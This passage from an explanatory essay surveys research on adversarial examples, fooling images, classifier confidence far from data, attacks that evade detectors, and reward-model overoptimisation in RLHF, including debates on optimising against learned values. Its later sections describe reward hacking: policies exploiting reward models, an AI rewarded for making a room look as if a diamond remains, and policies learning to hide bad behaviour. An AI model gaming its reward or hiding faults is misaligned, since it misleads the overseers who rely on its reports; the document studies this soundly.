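In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, for example, adversarial training raised the error on unaltered images by 7.9 points, and the resulting network was 45.8% accurate under attack. If the standard network scores 0% under the same attack, the robust network is the better choice only when q is above about 15%. The formula is a sensible way to combine N with a part of R, but q is hard to guess and may rise once attackers learn that a system is easy to fool. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they seldom are.

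Getting labels is a more practical problem. An ε-ball test reuses the labels of existing images, but Song and colleagues needed five votes on each of 10,000 pictures, or 50,000 human answers, to test one certified network. Testing another network would require new pictures, because the attacks were fairly specific to their target. When digits fooled one adversarially trained network, another with a different design still classified 93.7% of them correctly. Dunn and colleagues limited their human checks to save money, and Hu and colleagues reduced their task to "car" or "not car" to stay within budget. The contest would have allowed each team ten attacks a day.

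Replacing the human judges with a model would cut costs, but it is risky because most of the mistakes the best models make on easy questions are in visual perception. A model could still judge the obvious cases, with people judging the doubtful ones.

People also disagree near the edge of R, and poor instructions make the disagreement worse. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception for models that handle images and text, reports that many apparent failures of perception in a pilot came from questions that were not specific enough. The team rewrote the questions until independent annotators understood them the same way, and revised or dropped those that people answered inconsistently or too slowly. Song and colleagues chose digits and faces partly because workers would find CIFAR-10 labels more ambiguous.

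Dropping doubtful pictures makes the remaining labels much more reliable, but it also removes pictures that matter. A bicycle half hidden behind a parked van would fail the contest's rule, but a driver would be expected to see it. The rules also left room for argument, and one user asked the organisers what "occluded" means, according to Ecosyste.ms' *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples issues and pull requests*. For a picture like the half-hidden bicycle, a test could accept either "bicycle" or "abstain" and count only "bird" as an error. People would still have to agree that the picture doesn't show a bird, but this is often much easier than agreeing on what it does show.

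## How classifiers treat images nobody can recognise

Tests on recognisable images leave out nearly all of the full input space X. No label is correct for the remaining images, so a classifier's answers on them can't lower its accuracy, but they can still do harm. A thief can unlock a stolen phone with a meaningless pattern if the phone accepts it as the owner's face. A classifier's answers on static may also help explain adversarial examples, if the same flaw causes both its confidence on static and its errors on images close to photographs.

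### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to make pictures that a network labels with high confidence. The algorithm changes images at random and keeps the highest-scoring one for each class. The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures, but most of the results were "fooling images", which a network labels confidently even though people can't recognise them.

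One version of the algorithm altered pixels independently and produced static. Another evolved a formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, and produced regular patterns. On MNIST, both kinds of image reached 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, the static reached a median confidence of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image above 99%. The patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to the network's confidence on real photographs.

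Many of the patterns contain a detail typical of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a classifier only has to tell the classes apart, so one distinctive detail can produce a high score even if the rest of the object is missing. The region of input space with a given label can therefore be much larger than the part that contains real examples.

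Goodfellow and colleagues found that classifiers often give confident answers to random noise. They used the term "rubbish class" for inputs that belong to none of a task's classes, and counted any answer above 50% confidence on such an input as an error. A network trained on CIFAR-10 made this error on 93.4% of 1,000 noise samples, with an average confidence of 84.4%. About half of its wrong answers were "frog" and none were "airplane". But a single gradient step towards "airplane" turned a noise sample into a fooling image for that class about a quarter of the time.

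The experiment's noise came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For a network that takes pixel values between 0 and 1, about two thirds of these numbers would be out of range, so the experiment doesn't settle how such a network treats noise images whose pixel values are all in range.

It is also debatable whether fooling images lie entirely outside the recognisable-image set R. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people 48 evolved patterns and asked them to choose between the network's label and a random one. People chose the network's label 74% of the time. In another experiment, people matched labels to eight images of static and did better than chance on every image.

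These people had to pick an answer even if nothing seemed to fit. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied widely, and dropped to near chance once the experiments controlled for the choice of images and answers. Someone can guess that an orange blob is more like a bagel than a pinwheel without recognising a bagel, so most fooling images probably do lie outside R.

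### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% along almost every straight line leading away from the origin. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each one. If we multiply an input by a larger and larger number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Each class score then changes at a constant rate, so the fastest-growing score keeps getting further ahead. If there are only two classes and one score leads the other by α points, the softmax gives the leading class 73% confidence at α = 1 and 99.995% at α = 10.

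The proof requires that no two classes have exactly the same rates of change in the same piece, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. More importantly, the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because they have to stay in [0,1]^D and so can't be scaled up indefinitely.

Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident in its prediction, then clipped the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the clipped images.

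Some classifiers behave differently, such as radial basis function (RBF) networks, which compute their scores from the distances to stored examples. Hein and colleagues proved that far from the training data, these networks give every class nearly the same probability. Goodfellow and colleagues measured a 0% error rate on noise for an RBF network trained on MNIST. But RBF networks generalise poorly. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper models built on similar principles, every one that resisted adversarial changes had a high error rate on its training data.

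### Perceptual manifolds

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues studied the shape of the regions that networks label confidently. They define a network's perceptual manifold for class c as

PM = {x in [0,1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9}

where p(c | x) is the network's probability for class c. They collect samples from this set as follows:

1. Draw a grid of random static, with every value uniform between 0 and 1.
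2. Move the grid a small step along the gradient that increases log p(c | x).
3. Clip any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until p(c | x) is above 0.9.

They then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the eigenvalues λ_j of the samples' covariance matrix, which are the variances along D perpendicular directions:

PR = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

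If the samples vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If they vary equally in every direction, it is D.

To estimate the dimension d of a set of samples, the two-nearest-neighbour method divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest one. The share of samples for which this ratio exceeds μ should be μ^(−d), so the ratios get closer to 1 as d rises. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with d, so the estimates for networks are only lower bounds.

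| Images | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | at least 150 |
| CLIP at CIFAR-10 size, "a photo of a cat" | 2,650 | at least 412 |
| Full-size photographs of scenes | about 20 | about 45 |
| CLIP at full size | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

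The model CLIP turns images and captions into lists of numbers and measures how well they match by cosine similarity, which is at most 1. Salvatore and colleagues defined CLIP's perceptual manifold for a caption as the set of images that score above 0.6 with it. A cat photograph typically scores only about 0.3 with a simple caption, and white noise about 0.25, so the manifold leaves out ordinary photographs of cats. The images sampled from it looked like noise. Its dimension was about the same for strings of random letters as for real captions.

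Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. Salvatore and colleagues show this in plots but give no correlation coefficient. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy still had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016 for its ten classes, and all its samples looked like noise. Some samples from a network with 71.07% robust accuracy were recognisable as a horse, a dog and a deer, with ratios of 140, 133 and 80 for those classes. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

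The study left out networks that hide their gradients because sampling them would have needed much more computation. The search failed for one class in each of two robust networks.

### The case for a shared cause

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with more dimensions fills more of the cube and so comes closer to every point in it, whether that point is static or a photograph. Their argument would explain both why networks give confident answers on static and why adversarial examples exist near photographs. They call the gap between networks and people "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, and they suggest that networks can't become robust without closing it.

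If the argument is right, static should be further from low-dimensional regions than from high-dimensional ones. Searches that started from static covered a squared ℓ2 distance of about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and close to zero for the highest. Searches that started from photographs covered slightly shorter distances, which correlated strongly with the distances from static.

They also work out a toy model in which the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre. If R_eff is the root mean square of its half-axes, the expected squared distance from a random point is about

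(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R_eff)²

In a simulation with D = 3,072 and half-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

A squared distance of 50 is an ℓ2 distance of about 7. Shifting every value by 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by only 1.74, so an ordinary attack usually can't reach even the full-dimensional ellipsoid. Dimension also matters in the formula only if the ellipsoid is large, because when R_eff is close to zero, the squared distance is about 512 for every d. The model therefore doesn't show that high dimension alone causes adversarial examples.

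### What the dimension estimates measure

Strictly speaking, the perceptual manifold of every CIFAR-10 network, robust or not, has all 3,072 dimensions, because a network's probabilities change continuously. The two estimates therefore describe how the samples are spread, which depends on how the search produced them.

The participation ratio depends especially on the starting points. A million grids of untouched static would score about 3,063 by the same formula, slightly below 3,072 because the sample is finite. The standard network's figure of about 3,060 is what we would expect if the search hardly changed the static. If the search had started from photographs, the same network would probably have scored near 10, because tiny changes to photographs are also enough.

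For robust networks, the search has to move further and replaces more of the static, which lowers the ratio. The ratio is largely another measure of distance, so its correlation with distance provides little independent support for the theory. The study does show that for networks with higher robust accuracy near photographs, confident answers are also further from static.

The threshold may explain part of this trend. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on CIFAR-10 photographs that they label correctly, while standard networks are often above 95%. A 90% threshold is therefore much stricter for a robust network and leaves out many photographs that it labels correctly. Adversarial training could also make scores change more slowly everywhere, which would move confident regions away from both static and photographs even if dimension had no effect.

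In their comparison with people, Salvatore and colleagues represent human perception by labelled photographs, which are samples from the natural-image set N. But people also recognise drawings and grainy pictures, and the ε-ball around a single photograph extends in all 3,072 directions. If most of the recognisable set R consists of faint figures in static, a uniform sample of R could also have a participation ratio close to D. Researchers cannot run gradient ascent on a person to measure how close static is to an image that the person would confidently call a cat.

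An earlier study that also involved Fort and Ganguli found the opposite trend. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) searched random flat d-dimensional slices of the input space for images of a chosen class. Two flat surfaces usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, the dimension of the input space. If d is the smallest dimension at which the search reliably reaches 50% confidence, the class region's dimension is therefore about D − d.

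For a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, this method also gave more than 3,000 dimensions for every class. The regions had more dimensions in networks that were more robust to noise, blur and other random corruptions, in wider networks, and in networks trained on more data. Training on random labels lowered the dimension.

The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because resistance to random corruption is different from resistance to an attacker. They also use different confidence thresholds, and the slices extend outside the cube. Still, a lower dimension isn't a general sign of a better network.

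Fort and colleagues found that ensembles, which average the answers of several networks, had lower-dimensional regions than single networks. If low dimension were enough for robustness, ensembles should resist attacks well. But when Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an ensemble of twelve MNIST networks, it misclassified 91.1% of the altered digits, about as many as a single network. The two studies used different networks and data, so this is only weak evidence against the theory.

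### Large changes that keep the label

Another way to study a network far from photographs is to start from a photograph and damage it while keeping the network's answer. Borji introduced an attack of this kind in 2022, and in July 2026 measured how people, detectors and defences cope with it. The attack looks for an image x′ with

f(x′) = y and ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ε_l

where x is a correctly classified photograph, y is its label and ε_l is a large distance. Each step moves the image along the gradient that makes label y more probable. If the image is still too close to the original, the attack pushes it out to distance ε_l.

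In the five-person pilot, people recognised 85% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, 63% of the pictures at a distance of 5, and 8% at a distance of 16, while the network stayed nearly 100% confident of the original label. At 16, the largest distance, people answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time. Only 12 judgements were made at that distance, but the drop in recognition is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

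Borji's attack succeeded on every image even against an adversarially trained network that was 45% accurate under PGD. Across the defended CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between ordinary robustness and resistance to the large changes was about −0.02, but this is not very informative because the attack succeeded almost every time and resistance varied little. Adversarial training may move the regions that a network classifies confidently away from static, but the success rate shows that it doesn't prevent an attacker with no distance limit from reaching them.

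Another network seldom assigned the damaged images the same label. On ImageNet pictures, a second network assigned the original label only about 10% of the time at a moderate distance and almost never at larger distances. Ordinary adversarial examples transfer between networks much more readily.

### Adding a class for noise

On MNIST, adding a "none of these" class and training the network to use it for unrecognisable images didn't stop new ones from fooling it. Nguyen and colleagues added fooling images to the training data under this class, retrained the network, evolved new fooling images against it, and repeated the process. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and evolution still found new ones that the network misclassified with 99.99% confidence.

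On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the network's median confidence in newly evolved patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the network had partly learned to recognise the patterns' style. Users of the website Picbreeder had made pictures with the same kind of formula and named what they saw in them. The retrained network put 45 of 70 such pictures in the new class. If people agree with these names, the pictures are in R, so retraining can make a classifier reject images it should be able to label.

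Training on random noise has a similar weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network until it made no errors on noise, without losing accuracy on digits. But changing a noise sample by a single gradient step still produced an image that the network classified confidently.

In *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, Fan and Yezzi (2018) tested whether a noise class could also improve accuracy on photographs. They trained networks on parts of CIFAR-10, with and without five noise images for every real one. The noise class raised test accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.2 to 4.7 points, and the networks misclassified at most about 5 in 10,000 test photographs as noise. Other extra images, including single-colour rectangles and a mixture of several kinds of noise, lowered accuracy.

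Fan and Yezzi suggest that a network learns from noise what an object is not. Their test set contained only photographs, so their results don't show whether the network would assign static optimised by an attacker to the noise class.

### Training for low confidence

Hein and colleagues keep the original classes and instead train the network to be undecided on noise. For each noise image z, their method looks for the most confident answer within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 and penalises it. The training loss is

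average over photographs of [−log p(y | x)] + λ · average over z of [max over ‖u − z‖∞ ≤ 0.3 of log max_c p(c | u)]

A simpler version penalises confidence only at z. The table shows average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10. A network that gave all ten classes equal probability would score 10%.

| Images | Ordinary training | Noise only | Noise and its surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
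| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered by an attacker | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from 100 other classes (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs altered by an attacker | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

Penalising confident answers around each noise image almost completely removed them, and test error fell slightly, from 8.87% to 8.44%. This result held under a stronger attack than the one used in training, with 200 steps instead of 40. The method had no effect on photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training data than noise does.

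The last row also tests the shared-cause theory better than a correlation can, because Hein and colleagues changed the network's behaviour on noise and then measured the effect near photographs. They never trained it on altered photographs, yet its average confidence on these fell by more than a third, which suggests that the two failures are partly connected. But the attack still produced many confident answers near photographs after almost all of those near noise had gone, so confidence on noise is unlikely to be the main cause of adversarial examples. The experiment doesn't rule out a deeper common cause, since it covered only some kinds of noise and measured confidence rather than robust accuracy.

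### Abstention in practice

A network's low confidence on an input is a defence only if the system then rejects that input. Suppose a system's confidence threshold accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs. With Hein and colleagues' full method, the system would also accept 0.8% of the altered noise, 59.0% of the altered photographs and 71.1% of the CIFAR-100 photographs. With ordinary training, it would accept all the altered noise and all the altered photographs. Rejecting low-confidence inputs can therefore stop almost all the altered noise while letting through most of the unfamiliar photographs.

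A system can also use a network's internal values to detect faulty inputs. In *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, Gorbett and Blanchard (2020) trained a simple linear detector on the last hidden layer and the final probabilities. They tested it on four kinds of faulty input: pictures from unknown classes, corrupted pictures, adversarial examples and ordinary pictures that the network misclassified. When a faulty input was randomly paired with a correctly classified one, the detector gave the faulty input the higher suspicion score in 97.3% of pairs on CIFAR-10 and 94.1% on ImageNet. Gorbett and Blanchard warn that an attack on the hidden layer would probably defeat the detector.

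Borji tested such an attack on a similar defence. Two detectors based on the network's outputs flagged none of the heavily damaged CIFAR-10 images, because the network was fully confident about them. A third detector measured how far the network's internal values for an image lay from those for the training data. It caught every damaged image at a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary photographs.

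Borji then added the third detector's distance score to the attack's loss, so that the attack searched for images that would both keep their label and get a normal score from the detector. Detection fell to 0%, while at least 99% of the images kept their label and the changes stayed just as large. The attack worked equally well against a detector fitted to different data, so an attacker doesn't need a copy of the detector.

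## When an optimiser chooses the inputs

A program that searches for inputs with a high model score will find the model's errors, just as an attacker would, even if everyone involved wants the model to work. Suppose a classifier rates how much pictures look like a cat, and a program searches for the picture with the highest rating. We can infer little about the result from the classifier's accuracy on photographs, because the search can go anywhere in the full input space X.

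Errors too rare to show up in a test can decide the outcome of a search. Suppose one candidate in a million is a grid of static that the classifier rates above every real cat. A program that picks the highest-rated of 1,000 random candidates will pick static about 0.1% of the time. With ten million candidates, it will do so more than 99.99% of the time. Gradient ascent can find such images much faster than random sampling. A model that is nearly perfect on natural inputs can therefore mislead a search, and a more powerful search is more likely to find the model's errors.

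### The dispute about faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, argued in 2009 that human value is fragile. An AI that had learned every human value except the dislike of boredom might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment.

Katja Grace disagreed in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), writing that one could just as well call human faces fragile, since a face without a nose doesn't look typical. Yet image models don't leave out noses. Almost none of the faces on a website of computer-generated faces had anything blatantly wrong with them, although Grace once saw one made of neon green goo. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, just as a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. A system that learns from many examples is more likely to get everything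 slightly wrong, and Grace couldn't think of a slight error in values that would be catastrophic.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that Grace was looking at the wrong pictures. He argued that the relevant picture is the one a model rates as most face-like of all, and he did not expect it to look human.

Other commenters answered that face generators don't work this way. A generator turns random numbers into pictures that resemble its training data, without searching for the most face-like picture. One commenter set all the random numbers in a generator to zero, their most probable value, and got an ordinary face. Soares's defenders replied that someone who wants an excellent essay wants the one that scores highest for quality, not the most probable one, so the score has to be right about unusual essays too. An AI that chooses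 between possible futures would use a model of human values in the same way.

Both kinds of system exist, and a standard method for steering image generators includes both as special cases. Let p(x) be the probability of picture x under a model of natural images, and let p(face | x) be a classifier's probability that x shows a face. The generator then draws pictures with a probability proportional to

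p(x) · p(face | x)^w

With w = 1, this is Bayes' rule, and the generator samples from natural pictures of faces. As w grows, the classifier's score matters more, until the generator produces only the pictures that the classifier rates highest. Grace's argument is about small w and Soares's is about large w. A defender of Grace noted that programs that plan actions by this method behave similarly, since a larger w gives plans that score higher but are less realistic.

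Salvatore and colleagues found noise-like images by gradient ascent, which supports Soares's claim about ordinary networks. But the most robust classifiers sometimes yielded images of recognisable animals, so the result depends on the classifier as well as the search.

The two sides still disagree about whether a very capable AI could keep w small. Soares's defenders think it would lose too much capability, because a system that stays close to familiar plans can't do much better than the people who made those plans. One defender predicted that if a generator had learned from every kind of image except faces, steering it with a face classifier would produce nightmarish faces or none at all. The other side replied that a planner can learn from its own simulated plans, which makes new kinds of plan familiar, and that engineers can keep retraining the classifier along with the generator.

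They also warned that if the generator is much better than the classifier, a request for a happy person might produce a realistic picture of a corpse. Restricting a search to natural-looking outputs prevents it from returning static, but it doesn't guarantee that the output is what the user wanted.

### Rare mistakes and high stakes

The researcher Ege Erdil was less worried about AI than Grace was, but thought the face argument was one of the weakest in the essay. In a recorded conversation with Ronny Fernandez, who thought it was one of the strongest, Erdil accepted that a network can learn what faces look like. Nobody expects such a network to fail noticeably on ordinary examples. But Erdil thought we clearly would not trust what it had learned about faces enough to connect it to an arbitrarily powerful optimiser.

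Erdil also guessed that a million pictures from the website would include one or two very unrealistic faces. This hardly matters for a website, because a bad face does almost no harm and engineers can use it to improve the model. But if a single mistake could be catastrophic, good average performance does not protect against it, even if the mistake happens only once in a quadrillion uses.

Fernandez replied that the analogy was only meant to show that machine learning can pick up very complicated concepts. Fernandez would have trusted the face model even if the world depended on a single drawing of a face. Erdil objected that this tests the model on exactly the task it was trained for.

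Fernandez then suggested that the two tasks differ because people can judge almost perfectly whether a drawing looks like a face, but are much worse at judging whether a plan has worked. Erdil agreed that this difference was important. For example, if an AI has to keep a diamond safe in a room, there are many ways to make the room look as if the diamond is still there. Training on human judgement could then reward the AI for making the room look right after the diamond has gone.

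### Reward models

Developers of language models already optimise against learned scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. The developers then train the language model, which they call the policy, to write responses that get high scores. They usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the base model, which is the policy before this training:

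maximise over π: [average of r̂(x, y)] − β · K

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the base model, r̂(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. K is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over responses sampled from π. If every response sampled from π is twice as likely under π as under π₀, K is log 2, or about 0.69.

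The training can go wrong in very simple ways. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. The policy apologised more and more, and the training run collapsed. (The account is from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), which proposes a reward model that adapts as the policy changes.)

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the first careful measurements of this effect in OpenAI's *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained a second reward model, the proxy, on its preferences. They then optimised against the proxy and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score at first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the base model,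 then levelled off or fell as the policy moved further away.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how this limit depends on the number of human comparisons, M. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain over the base model is at most

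σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first term in the minimum limits the search, because a policy that stays close to the base model can't concentrate on the few best responses. The second comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and contain no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant response among those 2M, and the highest of n normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean.

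More data therefore helps very little. Doubling M raises the useful amount of drift by about 0.7. If p = 1, the limit on the gain with about 8 trillion comparisons is only twice the limit with 1,000.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then let each proxy choose the best of up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. The results are therefore much better evidence for very slow growth than for the exact formula, because they hardly distinguish the first two curves.

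The theory explains why the gain stops but not why it turns into a loss. Suppose the proxy scores each response by its expected true reward given the data. Searching harder then never lowers the expected true reward, because a response gets only an average score when the data provide no information about it. The gold score can fall only if the proxy gives high scores to responses without good evidence about them. Classifiers make a similar mistake when they label static with high confidence.

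A proxy can also be wrong without causing a fall in true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks the responses correctly, so choosing the response with the highest score does no harm. Errors matter when they favour the responses that a search will find.

A rising true score does not rule out harm either. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robots trained on a learned visual reward. They succeeded at the task more often, but one kind of failure also became more common. A test that measured only overall success would have missed the increase in that failure.

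### Accurate judges that train worse writers

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) compared how well a judge does on a fixed test with how well it trains a policy. The task was creative writing, and the judges were language models that read two stories and chose the better one. The gold judge, with 32 billion parameters, learned from Reddit votes, and smaller judges learned from its verdicts. At each step of training, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, and a small judge decided which one the policy should learn to prefer.

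Training raised one 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge from 60.0% to 83.2% on pairs of human-written stories. At first, using this judge to train a policy also gave better results than using its earlier version. The gold judge's rating of the policy peaked at 803 on the Elo scale, which is based on how often one competitor beats another. By step 460, the rating had fallen to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained with the earlier version of the judge. On the usual Elo scale, a 302-point gap means the gold judge would prefer the policy's peak version to its final version about 85% of the time.

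Raychev and colleagues also compared judges that reason in writing before answering with judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed set of test stories at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered at once trained a policy with a higher peak. The two kinds of judge had different training methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Still, accuracy on the fixed test didn't determine which judge trained the better policy.

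The gold judge is also a learned model. It agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of new pairs of human-written stories, but nobody knows how often it agrees with people about the strange stories a policy may write late in training. The fall from 803 to 501 shows that the two models came to disagree about the policy's stories. The fall probably reflects a real loss of quality, but only human readers could confirm that.

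### Whether fresh feedback is enough

Defenders of the usual training method say that a reward model only has to be right about what the current policy writes, not about every possible text. When the policy finds a flaw in the reward model, people see the flawed responses in the next batch they label, and those labels correct the reward model. Each batch allows a little more optimisation. On this view, poor robustness means only that training needs more human labels, and larger models tend to need fewer. The defenders also expect most such failures to be harmless, because a policy that exploits its reward model usually becomes a worse product, which companies have good reason to fix.

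The experiment by Raychev and colleagues doesn't test this proposal because the judge never received new labels, even though the policy's stories were new at every step. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on updated human feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

Sceptics doubt that people can supply labels fast enough. If each correction fixes only the flaw that people have just seen, the number of labels needed could grow exponentially. Image classifiers are still open to attack after years of adversarial training. The problem may be worse for a policy meant to outperform people. Its base model learned mostly from human writing, so it would need much longer training to acquire new abilities, which would give it more time to exploit the reward model. Some sceptics also worry that once training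 has rewarded bad behaviour, later corrections may teach the policy to hide it.

One sceptic suggested a more careful procedure, in which developers would train a policy against the current reward model, ask people to label its responses, and use the labels to improve the reward model. They would then discard that policy and retrain from the previous version. They would move on only when people approved of the result, so the policy they kept would never have learned from a reward that people had rejected. This would take many more labels, and the number of extra labels would roughly measure how much extra labelling work the reward model's lack of robustness creates.

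The other safeguard is the penalty for drifting from the base model. It limits the search, but *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* reports that, for the same amount of drift, a policy trained with the penalty had no higher gold score than one trained without it. In that experiment, the penalty therefore worked much like stopping the training early and didn't steer the policy away from the reward model's errors.

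K is also a poor measure of how hard a system has searched. The same work found that, for the same amount of optimisation, reinforcement learning led to a much larger K than picking the best of n responses. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, a policy's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while K rose only from about 0.001 to 0.007. Training software often reports K per token (a word or part of a word), so K over a whole answer may have been hundreds of times larger. Accuracy also fell on 320 other questions, where the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

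Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. This removes one target for the search, but Aouad and colleagues cite work that found the same rise and fall with these methods. The policy still learns from a limited set of judgements and can move to responses they don't cover.

### More capacity and more data

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, disagreed in 2018 about whether such errors would eventually disappear. Zack Davis quotes their exchange in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024).

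Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to produce "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learns, like those that adversarial examples reveal. The network would agree with people on its training data but not on special inputs that a powerful intelligence could find. Yudkowsky predicted that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove these errors, and that no competitive learning method would be free of them by the time people were building human-level AI. Yudkowsky still wanted the research to go ahead, and would have given Ian Goodfellow a billion dollars for it if Goodfellow could use the money well.

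Christiano thought that the networks of the time were probably too small. A network needs to be larger and have more data to classify every small variation of a photograph correctly than to get most photographs right. Christiano expected adversarial training to work against small changes to natural images if the network was large enough and had enough data, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

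Davis leans cautiously towards Christiano's view. An attack on Mądry and colleagues' robust digit classifier, if allowed to make large enough changes, turns a 9 into a 7 or a 4 by deleting part of its loop, much as a person would. Davis gives more weight to Gaziv and colleagues' finding that changes designed to fool robust networks also change what people see. If the errors of robust networks increasingly resemble human errors, better methods and more computing power may eventually remove most of the errors that don't.

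Later results partly support both predictions. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen considerably, as Christiano's view would suggest. But Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance even on this simple test would take hundreds of millions of times more computation. Both predictions could turn out to be right, because Christiano's covered only small changes to natural images, while Yudkowsky's was about realistic amounts of computing power and an intelligence that can search well beyond a small neighbourhood.

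Some evidence suggests that larger networks see more like people do, even without adversarial training. When a picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, people identify it by shape about 96% of the time. A commenter on Davis's essay pointed to a network with about 20 billion parameters that does so 87% of the time, more than any earlier network. Another commenter suspected that researchers had changed the training as well as the size to get this result. Either way, we can infer little from a preference for shape about how the network would respond to an input that an optimiser chose.

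### When people can't supply the label

The first comment on Davis's essay raises a problem that a larger network can't solve. Adversarial training can give the attacker's input the label of an existing example only because the attacker has to stay close to that example. If the attacker is a powerful AI looking for the best possible future, it may propose almost anything, and no labelled example is close enough to provide a label.

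Developers could ask people to judge these proposals directly, but this would be slow for networks that need huge numbers of labels. People might also be wrong, because human values may have weak points like those that Gaziv and colleagues found in human vision. If so, a search for proposals that people approve of would find ones that mislead them. The human oracle can answer "no label" for static, but someone who has been misled will answer confidently.

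One reply is that people can investigate an input before they judge it. Another commenter argued that neither brains nor networks handle completely unfamiliar inputs well at first, and that people come to understand them by experimenting, thinking in words and telling each other what they have learned. Someone who can't tell from a picture whether the diamond is still there can open the case and test the stone. This makes human judgement much harder to fool, but each label takes far more work, and a search can produce new proposals much faster than people can investigate them.
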